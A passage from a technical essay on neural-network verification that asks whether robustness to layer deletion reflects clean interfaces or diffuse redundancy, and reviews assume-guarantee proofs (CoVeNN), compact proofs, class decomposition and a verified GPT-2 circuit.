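Without a shortcut, each set of deleted layers needs its own proof, and each proof must cover all the remaining layers together. Checking only the largest sets isn't enough, because deleting a third layer can sometimes undo part of the damage from deleting the first two. A guarantee for up to three missing layers therefore has to cover 5,488 damaged networks.

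The guarantee may also have to exempt some layers. Garcia deleted the layer of GPT-2 Medium that his scores marked as the least safe to remove, and perplexity rose from about 19 to 9,861. By any reasonable standard of acceptable output, a guarantee that covers every layer of that model is false even for k = 1.

Research on the failure of individual neurons offers a way to avoid checking every set. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi, 2017) derives a limit on the error from the number of failed neurons, the weights, the layer sizes, the depth of the failure and the steepness of the activation function. Testing every possible failure would lead to a "discouraging combinatorial explosion".

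A similar shortcut is possible for layers. If deleting layer i changes the output by at most d_i, whichever other layers are already missing, then deleting any k layers changes the output by at most the sum of the k largest d_i. A verifier needs only 32 of these bounds, one per layer, but each must hold for every combination of missing layers, so it would have to come from a general argument.

This works well when robustness comes from many small contributions. If no donor provides more than 1% of a charity's income, losing any five donors reduces that income by at most 5%. But it works badly for backups. In the max(a, b) example, deleting one part does no harm while the other is present, but lowers the output by 1 when the other is missing. Both parts therefore have d = 1, and the limit doesn't account for the backup.

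El Mhamdi also distinguishes crashed neurons, which stop working, from "Byzantine" neurons, which send arbitrary values. Deleting a layer resembles a crash. A layer that receives an unusual input keeps running and may output wrong values, which is closer to the Byzantine case.

Tolerance to a missing component does not imply tolerance to one that produces bad output. If a and b should both be 1, max(a, b) still returns 1 when a drops to 0, but it returns 100 when a jumps to 100. The median of three copies tolerates both failures, because a single wrong value can't move the median outside the range of the other two. Even a complete set of deletion experiments would therefore be evidence only about missing layers.

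### From average damage to the worst case

Let D(x) be the damage that some change to the network does on input x. A typical robustness experiment supports a claim of this form:

the average of D(x) over the sampled inputs is at most δ

A proof needs a much stronger one:

D(x) ≤ δ for every x that satisfies A

The average KL divergence limits how common bad inputs can be. KL divergence is never negative, so if its average is 0.036, at most 3.6% of inputs can have a divergence of 1 or more. But this limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample, not to inputs chosen to cause failures.

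Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation". Unlike an ordinary ablation, a proof must allow for the parts it does not explain taking the most harmful values possible. In their models, the effect of a number's position on the attention scores seemed unimportant, and setting that effect to zero left accuracy at 99.9%. Their shorter proofs still had to allow for the worst effect that position could have.

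The same gap affects the search for a contract. In a worked example, Duong and colleagues split a small network in two, with two activations at the boundary. On sampled inputs, the first activation lies between −2 and 2 and the second between −4 and 4. At first, the verifier can prove only the wider ranges of −5 to 5 and −10 to 10. The sampled ranges are probably too narrow to hold for every input, but the proven ones are too wide for the rest of the proof. The method tries ranges in between and corrects them until it reaches −4 to 4 and −7 to 7, which it can prove and which are narrow enough.

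We would expect a simple contract between these extremes if the layers have clean interfaces, but if they compensate for each other, there may be no such contract that consists only of separate ranges, however carefully someone adjusts them.

### Error growth through residual blocks

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. If g has constant K, then for all x and y

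‖ g(x) − g(y) ‖ ≤ K ‖ x − y ‖

In a residual block x + g(x), the direct connection passes on the difference between two vectors unchanged, and g can add up to K times as much. One block can therefore magnify the difference by a factor of 1 + K, and L blocks by (1 + K)^L. With 32 blocks and a constant of only 0.1, the worst case is

1.1^32 ≈ 21

An initial uncertainty of 0.01 could grow to 0.21. If every block also adds its own error of size ε, these errors can total about 201ε by the end.

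This estimate is pessimistic because it ignores direction. Blocks with the same constant of 0.1 could each shrink the difference by 10%, leaving about 3% of it after 32 blocks. If each block added the largest change its constant allows, but at right angles to the existing difference, the difference would grow by only about 17% in total.

Self-repair also depends on direction. A block that helps correct an error might compute g(x) = −0.1x, which reduces any difference in its input. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.1, the same as for g(x) = 0.1x, which increases the difference. A proof that uses only the constant therefore treats a repairing block as another source of error.

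*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) derives a similar worst-case limit for plain networks, one weight at a time. It multiplies the error by the absolute values of the weights in each layer, which removes every minus sign, so errors cannot cancel. If two neurons each have an error of 0.1 and the next neuron subtracts one from the other, the real error is 0 but the limit is 0.2.

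Lowering the Lipschitz constants would tighten such limits, but it might also impair learning. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) points out that the constant has to be high enough for a network to learn, but does not establish how high it must be.

The measurements by Gross and colleagues show how far a worst-case estimate can be from the real error. In one of their models, the unexplained part of the attention scores is the product of four matrices. It changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. Bounding the size of each matrix separately and multiplying the bounds gives an estimate of about 43 by one standard measure of size and 2,732 by another that takes less computation. A more careful method brought the estimate down to 5.67.

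This model has only one layer, so such overestimates may arise in many more places in a deep network. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up across layers. If so, a network could be reliable in practice even though no one could write a compact contract explaining why.

### Experiments that could separate the two readings

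Four experiments would help to distinguish clean interfaces from diffuse redundancy:

| Prediction about | Clean interfaces | Diffuse redundancy | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing several layers | If the boundaries share one contract, the property it proves survives any combination of deletions | With backups, the joint damage far exceeds the sum; with small contributions, it is close to the sum | Joint deletion |
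| New early layers | The property holds for every part that meets the contract | Some parts meet the one-layer contract but the network still fails | Replacement by a component built only to the contract |
| Vectors that the contract allows | None leads to an unacceptable output | Some do, especially combinations that the original layers never produce | Adversarial search within the assumed set |
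| Dependence on later layers | Deletion need not do more harm when later layers can't respond | Deletion does more harm if later layers were repairing the damage | Deletion with the later layers held fixed |

Joint-deletion tests should use a yes-or-no property chosen in advance, such as whether the correct digit has the highest score. A rise in perplexity is harder to interpret because errors from the two deletions can compound even if neither layer backs up the other. If two layers are each safe to delete alone but not together, that would count against a single contract shared by all the boundaries around them, but not against contracts that differ from one boundary to the next.

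Replacement and adversarial search both require a written contract. In the compensation example, a search of the separate ranges would soon find the vector (1, 1), which gives a sum of 2. The researchers could then add the relation p + q = 1 and search again. The number of relations they had to add before the failures stopped would roughly measure how compact the contract could be. A handful would be evidence of a clean interface, and many thousands evidence of diffuse redundancy.

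A harmful vector disproves the contract, but it doesn't necessarily show that the network fails, because the network may never produce that vector. A search that finds no harmful vectors doesn't prove the contract.

Rushing and Nanda ran a version of the last experiment on attention heads. They ablated a head while freezing the outputs of all later components, first with the normalisation factor also frozen and then with it free to adjust. Letting it adjust recovered a significant part of the loss. A proof about one of these heads might therefore have to include the final normalisation, even if no other component responds.

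Later layers can worsen damage as well as repair it. If they normally worsen it, freezing them will make a deletion look less harmful than it is. The freezing experiment also can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight. Telling them apart requires deleting the later component alone.

### Whether redundancy gives a proof more room

One objection is that redundancy should make verification easier, because a network that tolerates damage accepts a wider range of vectors. The set W is then larger, which leaves more room for a short contract to fit between R and W.

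A verifier can sometimes ignore one of two redundant parts. Suppose the late layers compute max(a, b), the output must be at least 1, and both parts always supply 1. Then the contract "a is at least 1" is enough, with no condition on b.

But that proof depends on the first part working for every input. If the first part supplies 1 on some inputs and the second part supplies it on the others, R contains the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Separate ranges for a and b that cover both vectors also allow (0, 0), which gives an output of 0. The contract "a or b is at least 1" is short and correct, but neither part can guarantee it alone. Language models may be closer to this case, since self-repair varies greatly between tokens and different neurons perform it on different prompts.

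The late layers also have to tolerate more error than the proof estimates. If they can tolerate five times the real error, but the proof overestimates that error by a factor of 20, the proof fails even though the network is safe.

Many small contributions could help more, if a verifier can prove they are small. If no block ever adds an update longer than c, one block can increase the distance between two vectors by at most 2c, however steep its response. Over 32 blocks, the distance grows by at most 64c, so growth is linear rather than exponential. The experiments usually measure typical updates, so a verifier would still have to prove the maximum.

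### Whether a joint guarantee is already a contract

Another objection is that the distinction between the two readings is artificial, because a guarantee about several layers together is also a contract. In the compensation example, a verifier could treat the two blocks as a single component that guarantees p + q = 1. If that guarantee passes the four tests, the boundary after the second block has a clean interface despite the compensation.

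That is correct, but the size of the group matters. If the cost of a proof doubles with every layer in a group, the total cost for 32 layers in groups of m is

(32 / m) · 2^m

| Layers per group | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 4 | 128 |
| 8 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 131,072 |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion |

A group of layers has to include both a component and whatever repairs its loss. If compensation stayed within groups of four neighbouring layers, the proof would take only twice as much work, but if it spanned half the network, the proof would take about 2,000 times as much. If the final normalisation step made the repair, the group would have to extend to the end of the network.

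A k-of-n guarantee, such as "at least 30 of the 32 layers do their job", raises a different problem because it assumes that someone has defined each layer's job. In triple modular redundancy, the designers specify what each copy should do, so it is clear when a copy has failed. In a deletion experiment, the failed layers are the ones removed. But no layer is missing in normal use, so proving that at most two layers fail on any input would still require a contract for every layer, defining what counts as failure.

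## What attempts to verify networks piece by piece have found

At least one working tool proves properties of deep image networks by splitting them between layers, and other projects divide a network by path, class or task. None of this work was about deleting or swapping layers, so any link between its results and layer robustness is an inference.

### How CoVeNN splits a proof

An ordinary verifier examines the whole network at once. It starts with a region of inputs, such as all images whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most ε, and a property that the output must have. It expresses the property as a function f(x) that is at least 0 exactly when the output is acceptable, then computes a lower bound on f over the region. A bound of 0 or more proves the property. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the true minimum of f may still be 0 or more, so the verifier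 splits the problem into cases and tries again.

Keeping track of every layer takes a lot of memory. On residual networks of increasing depth, two of the best verifiers, NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN, could handle 9 residual blocks on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory but ran out at 12. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong and colleagues get around this limit with a program called CoVeNN. It gives an existing verifier one piece of the network at a time and joins the results with the assume-guarantee rule:

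1. **Cut the network.** CoVeNN prefers cuts that fall at the input of a layer, that few numbers cross and that come late in the network. It makes each piece as large as the verifier can handle.
2. **Bound the activations.** The verifier computes a minimum and a maximum for every neuron at the first cut, then uses those ranges as the input region for the next piece. The ranges are certain to hold but may be very wide.
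3. **Check the last piece.** If the required property follows from the ranges at the last cut, the proof is complete.
4. **Guess narrower ranges.** If it doesn't follow, CoVeNN searches for inputs that push each neuron as low and as high as possible. The resulting ranges are probably too narrow, so it picks values between these and the proved ones.
5. **Correct the guess.** Suppose the guess is that a neuron's output Y is at least b, and the verifier can prove only that Y − b ≥ −1. Then Y ≥ b − 1 is certain, and b − 1 becomes the new minimum.

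CoVeNN then returns to the last piece with the improved ranges. In the experiments it could repeat this for up to four rounds or one hour.

In a residual network, a cut through the middle of a block crosses both the block's own layers and the path around them. Preferring cuts that few numbers cross therefore favours cutting between blocks.

The small example mentioned earlier has two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1, and the property is that output y_1 exceeds output y_2. CoVeNN's first guess for the two activations at the cut is ±3 and ±5. The verifier can't prove this, but it misses by only 1 for one activation and 2 for the other, which gives the contract:

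⟨|x_1| ≤ 2 and |x_2| ≤ 1⟩ first part ⟨|n_1| ≤ 4 and |n_2| ≤ 7⟩

⟨|n_1| ≤ 4 and |n_2| ≤ 7⟩ second part ⟨y_1 > y_2⟩

The verifier can prove both lines, and together they prove the property for the whole network.

### What CoVeNN proved

Duong and colleagues tested seven networks with 20 properties each. Four were residual networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, and the properties required the label to stay the same under small changes to an image. The other three were autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. For these, the reconstruction had to stay close to the original image under small changes. The table gives the number of properties proved:

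| Network | Layers | Parameters | Pieces | CoVeNN | CoVeNN without steps 4 and 5 | NeuralSAT alone | αβ-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 10,000 | 1–2 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 39,000 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 15,000 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, 6 blocks | 20 | 113,000 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Classifier, 12 blocks | 38 | 230,000 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
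| Classifier, 18 blocks | 56 | 348,000 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, 36 blocks | 110 | 706,000 | 3 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 140) | | | | 95 | 45 | 14 | 11 |

The counts for each network come from the version submitted for review. The conference slides give the same totals of 95, 45 and 14, and the published abstract reports the same nearly sevenfold advantage over existing verifiers.

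That advantage comes mostly from needing less memory. The classifier with 6 blocks fits whole in the graphics card's memory, so CoVeNN didn't split it and proved exactly as many properties as NeuralSAT. A card with more memory would probably narrow the gap on the deeper networks. Running the verifiers on an ordinary processor didn't solve the problem, because either a single pass took more than half an hour or the operating system stopped the program.

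The number of properties proved also depends on the verifier. CoVeNN proved 95 when it used NeuralSAT for the individual pieces, but 59 with αβ-CROWN. Almost all of the shortfall was on two of the autoencoders. Duong and colleagues suspect that this is because αβ-CROWN only partly supports one of the autoencoders' layer types and because they did not tune it as its developers would.

The 45 unproved properties may still be true. On the deep autoencoder, CoVeNN ran out of time while still narrowing ranges in 15 of the 20 cases. Narrowing more ranges at once doesn't always help. CoVeNN proved 83 properties when it worked on 64 neurons per round and 95 with 128, but only 91 or 92 with 256, because checking so many guesses used up the time.

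### Whether CoVeNN's contracts make a clean interface

The contracts do well on three of the four tests for a clean interface. They are much shorter than the pieces they summarise, the verifier can check them, and they were strong enough for 13 of the 20 properties. The 36-block classifier averages about 9,400 neurons per layer, so a minimum and a maximum for each neuron in a layer would take roughly 19,000 numbers, compared with about 235,000 parameters in a third of the network.

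For those 13, the ranges computed in step 2 were already good enough. Separate ranges leave out every relation between neurons, so the proofs would have failed if the later layers had depended heavily on activations cancelling each other out across the cuts. This is evidence against an extreme version of the diffuse reading, in which no boundary has a usable contract.

But the contracts fail the test of independence, because CoVeNN computes the ranges from the weights of one network and the region around one image. Another image needs new ranges. Small regions also favour this method, because when the pixels can barely change, most activations can barely change either, and even separate ranges stay narrow. A contract that covered every photograph of a cat would have to allow much more variation.

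The 110-layer network also has only two cuts. Each piece contains about 12 blocks, and within a piece the verifier analyzes many layers together and can track some relations between neurons. More cuts would discard more of these relations. The result shows only that useful contracts exist at a few chosen boundaries.

The experiments can't show whether networks that tolerate deletion are easier to verify. All seven networks, including the autoencoders, contain residual blocks, so there is no plain network for comparison. The blocks also have a convolution (a bank of filters) on the path around the other layers, so each block computes h(x) + g(x) instead of x + g(x). Deleting g would leave h(x) rather than the input x. Duong and colleagues did not measure the effect of such a deletion.

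The proof rule doesn't need residual connections, since the network in the small example has none. A network that fails when it loses a single layer could therefore still have a valid proof by parts.

### Contracts from patterns of active neurons

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse et al., 2019) presents Prophecy, a method that looks for contracts in the on/off patterns of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. A contract might be that the network gives a particular answer whenever neurons 3 and 8 in some layer are on and neuron 12 is off. The component is then everything after that layer, and the pattern is the assumption on its input.

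A pattern of this kind could be much shorter than 19,000 numbers, and checking whether a vector fits it is trivial. But it covers only the inputs that produce it, and it refers to particular neurons of one network, so it would no longer apply after retraining.

Duong and colleagues, a competing team, list several limits of Prophecy. It uses a computationally intensive decision-tree algorithm, depends on training data, and records patterns at a single layer chosen by the user. It does not support residual networks, and its published results are for a few small networks such as ACAS Xu. If they are right, Prophecy has not been tried on the kind of network used in most deletion experiments. Short patterns in small networks would fit with clean interfaces, but they can't settle whether deep residual networks have such interfaces.

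### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Each of CoVeNN's proofs covers slight variations on one image. Gross and colleagues instead proved accuracy bounds that cover all of the roughly 16.8 million possible input sequences for their models, which pick the largest of four numbers.

Their models have only one layer, so the components are three paths through it. One path decides how much attention each number receives, another turns the chosen numbers into scores for the possible answers, and a third runs directly from the last number to the output. Gross and colleagues worked out that the models pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy the number that receives the most. The more of this explanation a proof used, the less computation it needed:

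| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Treat the three paths separately and check a reduced set of sequences | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also replace the attention matrices with simple approximations | 2^21 | 31.6% |

Gross and colleagues proved that if a model is right on certain simple sequences made from an input's own numbers, it must also be right on that input. They therefore only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers. This cut the computation by a factor of about 4 million and lowered the accuracy they could prove by less than 5 percentage points. The next reduction cut the computation by a further factor of 16 but lowered the provable accuracy by another 25 points.

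The largest losses came from the compounding errors described earlier. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the four matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case estimate of the combined error made the guarantee useless.

The 151 models also differed in how well the simple description of attention fitted them. Among proofs of the same length, a better fit gave a tighter guarantee, but even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, fit explained only about 41% of the variation. Splitting a model into parts was therefore useful only to the extent that each part had an accurate, simple description. The models gave nearly perfect answers whether or not such a description was available.

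The results favour neither explanation of layer robustness, because these models have no boundary between successive layers. They show that a network can be reliable even when a piece-by-piece proof gives a weak guarantee. CoVeNN verified 110 layers, probably because it started from a tiny region of inputs and its verifier used the exact weights inside each piece.

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call compact proofs a promising approach because the proofs take account of many of the qualities of a good scientific explanation. This judgement does not address whether the proofs will work for large models. Jaburi had also contributed the text of one of the original proofs.

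### Components for classes

Dividing a classifier between layers may be the wrong choice if its computation is organised by class. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) instead make one component for each class by copying the trained classifier, keeping its weights fixed, and learning which half of its neurons or channels to switch off in each copy. The final answer is the class whose component gives the highest score.

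They call a network decomposable if the result meets a contract with three conditions. The combined components must agree with the original network on at least 90% of difficult inputs. Each component must be at least 30% smaller than the original. And no two components may overlap too much, where the overlap between the sets of units S_i and S_j is

overlap = |S_i ∩ S_j| / |S_i ∪ S_j|

and must be at most 0.5. The difficult inputs are the 20% with the smallest margin between the top two scores. These should lie near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input changes the predicted class.

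A small version of the language model BERT met the contract when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Its components disagreed with the original on 5.2% of difficult inputs, or 6.4% with an allowance for sampling error, and the largest overlap was 0.36. The same model failed when it sorted news into four categories, because its components disagreed with the original 21% of the time. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and the transformer DeiT-small, also failed because their components disagreed with the original too often.

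Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers store information about each class in separate parts, while vision models spread it across shared features. They have little evidence for such a general difference. It comes from one small language model, which failed one of its two tasks, and from two vision models tested on a single set of images. They acknowledge that the two language tasks differ in several ways, so the reason for that failure is unclear.

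A feature can also be shared without being redundant. If one feature helps to recognise ten classes, removing it may harm all ten, and there may be no other part that can replace it. The failure of the vision models is therefore evidence against a clean division by class, but not evidence of redundancy.

Even in the successful case, only the whole group of components meets the contract. For the hardest class, the component disagreed with the original on 51% of its difficult inputs, but the combined answer was wrong on only about 5% because scores from the other components made up for many of its errors. An engineer replacing that component would therefore have no reliable guarantee to build to.

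One of the comparison methods shows how far tolerance to damage can be from modularity. Wanda removes individual weights according to their size and how active their inputs are. When it removed half the weights, the components disagreed with the original on only 1% of difficult inputs, but the largest overlap was 0.994. The network tolerated the loss very well and still gave almost the same subnetwork for every class. (Wanda does not try to separate classes, so this doesn't show that separation was impossible.)

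Lee and colleagues measured what they call a contract on a sample but did not prove it. Their allowance for sampling error also leaves a gap, because an input with a small margin isn't necessarily close to the decision boundary. They write in the introduction that decomposition makes verification more scalable, but they report no verification experiment and list the link to verification as future work.

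### A verified circuit with a backup beside it

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) is the only one of these projects to prove something about a language model the size of GPT-2 Small, and it also found a backup for the part it verified. It studied circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that can do a task when everything else in the model is set to zero. The main task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and a second was to choose between two kinds of closing bracket.

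Somani first searched for circuits that did these tasks without mistakes. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second, found using more prompts, was right on 255 of 256. A third was right on all 512 new prompts, but it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. The best quotation circuit needed only 17 connections and made one mistake in 512 prompts.

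Both tasks consist of finding the opening mark and copying its type, so Somani concludes that the model distributes two very similar computations differently. The bracket result fits the diffuse reading, since many heads each seem to contribute a little. But the search may have missed a smaller circuit that also works.

Even a small circuit from GPT-2 was too hard to verify directly, because attention multiplies variables together and normalisation involves division and square roots, which are difficult for a solver. Somani therefore trained a version of the model with simpler attention and activation functions, then removed its 25 normalisation steps. These changes raised its loss on general text from 3.13 to 3.21. He also replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that choose positions by fixed rules, then adjusted only those heads' weights.

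The resulting circuit has three connections:

token vectors → first MLP → one head in a later layer → output

Somani proved four properties of it for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts:

- it always chooses the right quotation mark;
- changes to irrelevant text do not affect the choice;
- each of the three connections is necessary for at least some prompts;
- the choice stays the same if every entry of the final vector changes by up to 0.01.

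Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to establish the first property. The last is different because it covers infinitely many vectors. Let m be the amount by which the right mark's logit exceeds the wrong one's, and let u and v be the output weights for the two marks. If no entry of the final vector changes by more than ε, the right mark stays ahead whenever

m > ε · Σ |u_i − v_i|

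For example, if m = 3 and the sum is 200, the choice is safe for any ε below 0.015. The smallest safe value in Somani's proof was about 0.0151.

With normalisation removed, only a linear step remains after the model's last boundary, so the contract there is a single inequality that describes exactly which vectors lead to the right choice. This is the easiest boundary to describe. The proof doesn't give a similar inequality for the middle of the network, where many nonlinear layers still follow.

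Before installing any programs, Somani removed the two chosen heads from the model. The model still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, or 98%. Removing the whole circuit that contained the heads reduced the number of right choices to 710, not far above the 640 expected from guessing. Other parts of the model can therefore largely compensate for the loss of the two heads.

A proof that a part is necessary thus depends on which other parts the researcher has removed. Somani set every alternative to zero in the final circuit, so all three connections are needed for one of the two types of quotation mark. The alternatives still run in the full model, so a head that is necessary in the circuit can be almost dispensable there.

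Training made this redundancy a bigger obstacle to verification. When Somani installed the programs and retrained the whole model, it reached perfect accuracy on the quotation task, but he could then remove both programs without changing the model's choices. Training had extended the existing backup to the remaining 24 prompts. In the final version, he therefore froze the rest of the model, which leaves the backup in place but prevents training from strengthening it.

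The proof also covers only the circuit. Somani checked that the full model makes the right choice on all 1,280 prompts, but he did not derive this from the circuit's properties. One way to derive it would be to prove that everything outside the circuit changes each entry of the final vector by less than 0.01. Such a small effect seems very unlikely in a model with more than a hundred other heads, so a proof about the whole model would probably also have to describe what the backup does.

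Somani says he built the verified circuit and did not find it in the original model. The result shows that engineers can create a component with a precise contract inside a network that also has redundancy, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such components. The guarantee also fails on at least one short input outside the list of 1,280, which Somani kept as an example.

### The current scale of verification

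Duong and colleagues report that the deepest network in the annual competition for neural network verifiers grew from 6 layers to 21 by 2024. Their own 110-layer classifier is about five times as deep but has only 706,000 parameters. The smallest GPT-2 language model has about 175 times as many, and the largest Llama2 model in the layer-skipping experiments about 100,000 times as many.

None of these proofs covers a complete language model on ordinary text. The networks that CoVeNN verified have no attention layers, and each proof covers a small region around one image. Gross and colleagues' guarantees cover every input, but their models have only about 8,300 parameters. Somani used a model of roughly GPT-2's size, but his proof covers three connections, 1,280 prompts and a choice between two tokens.
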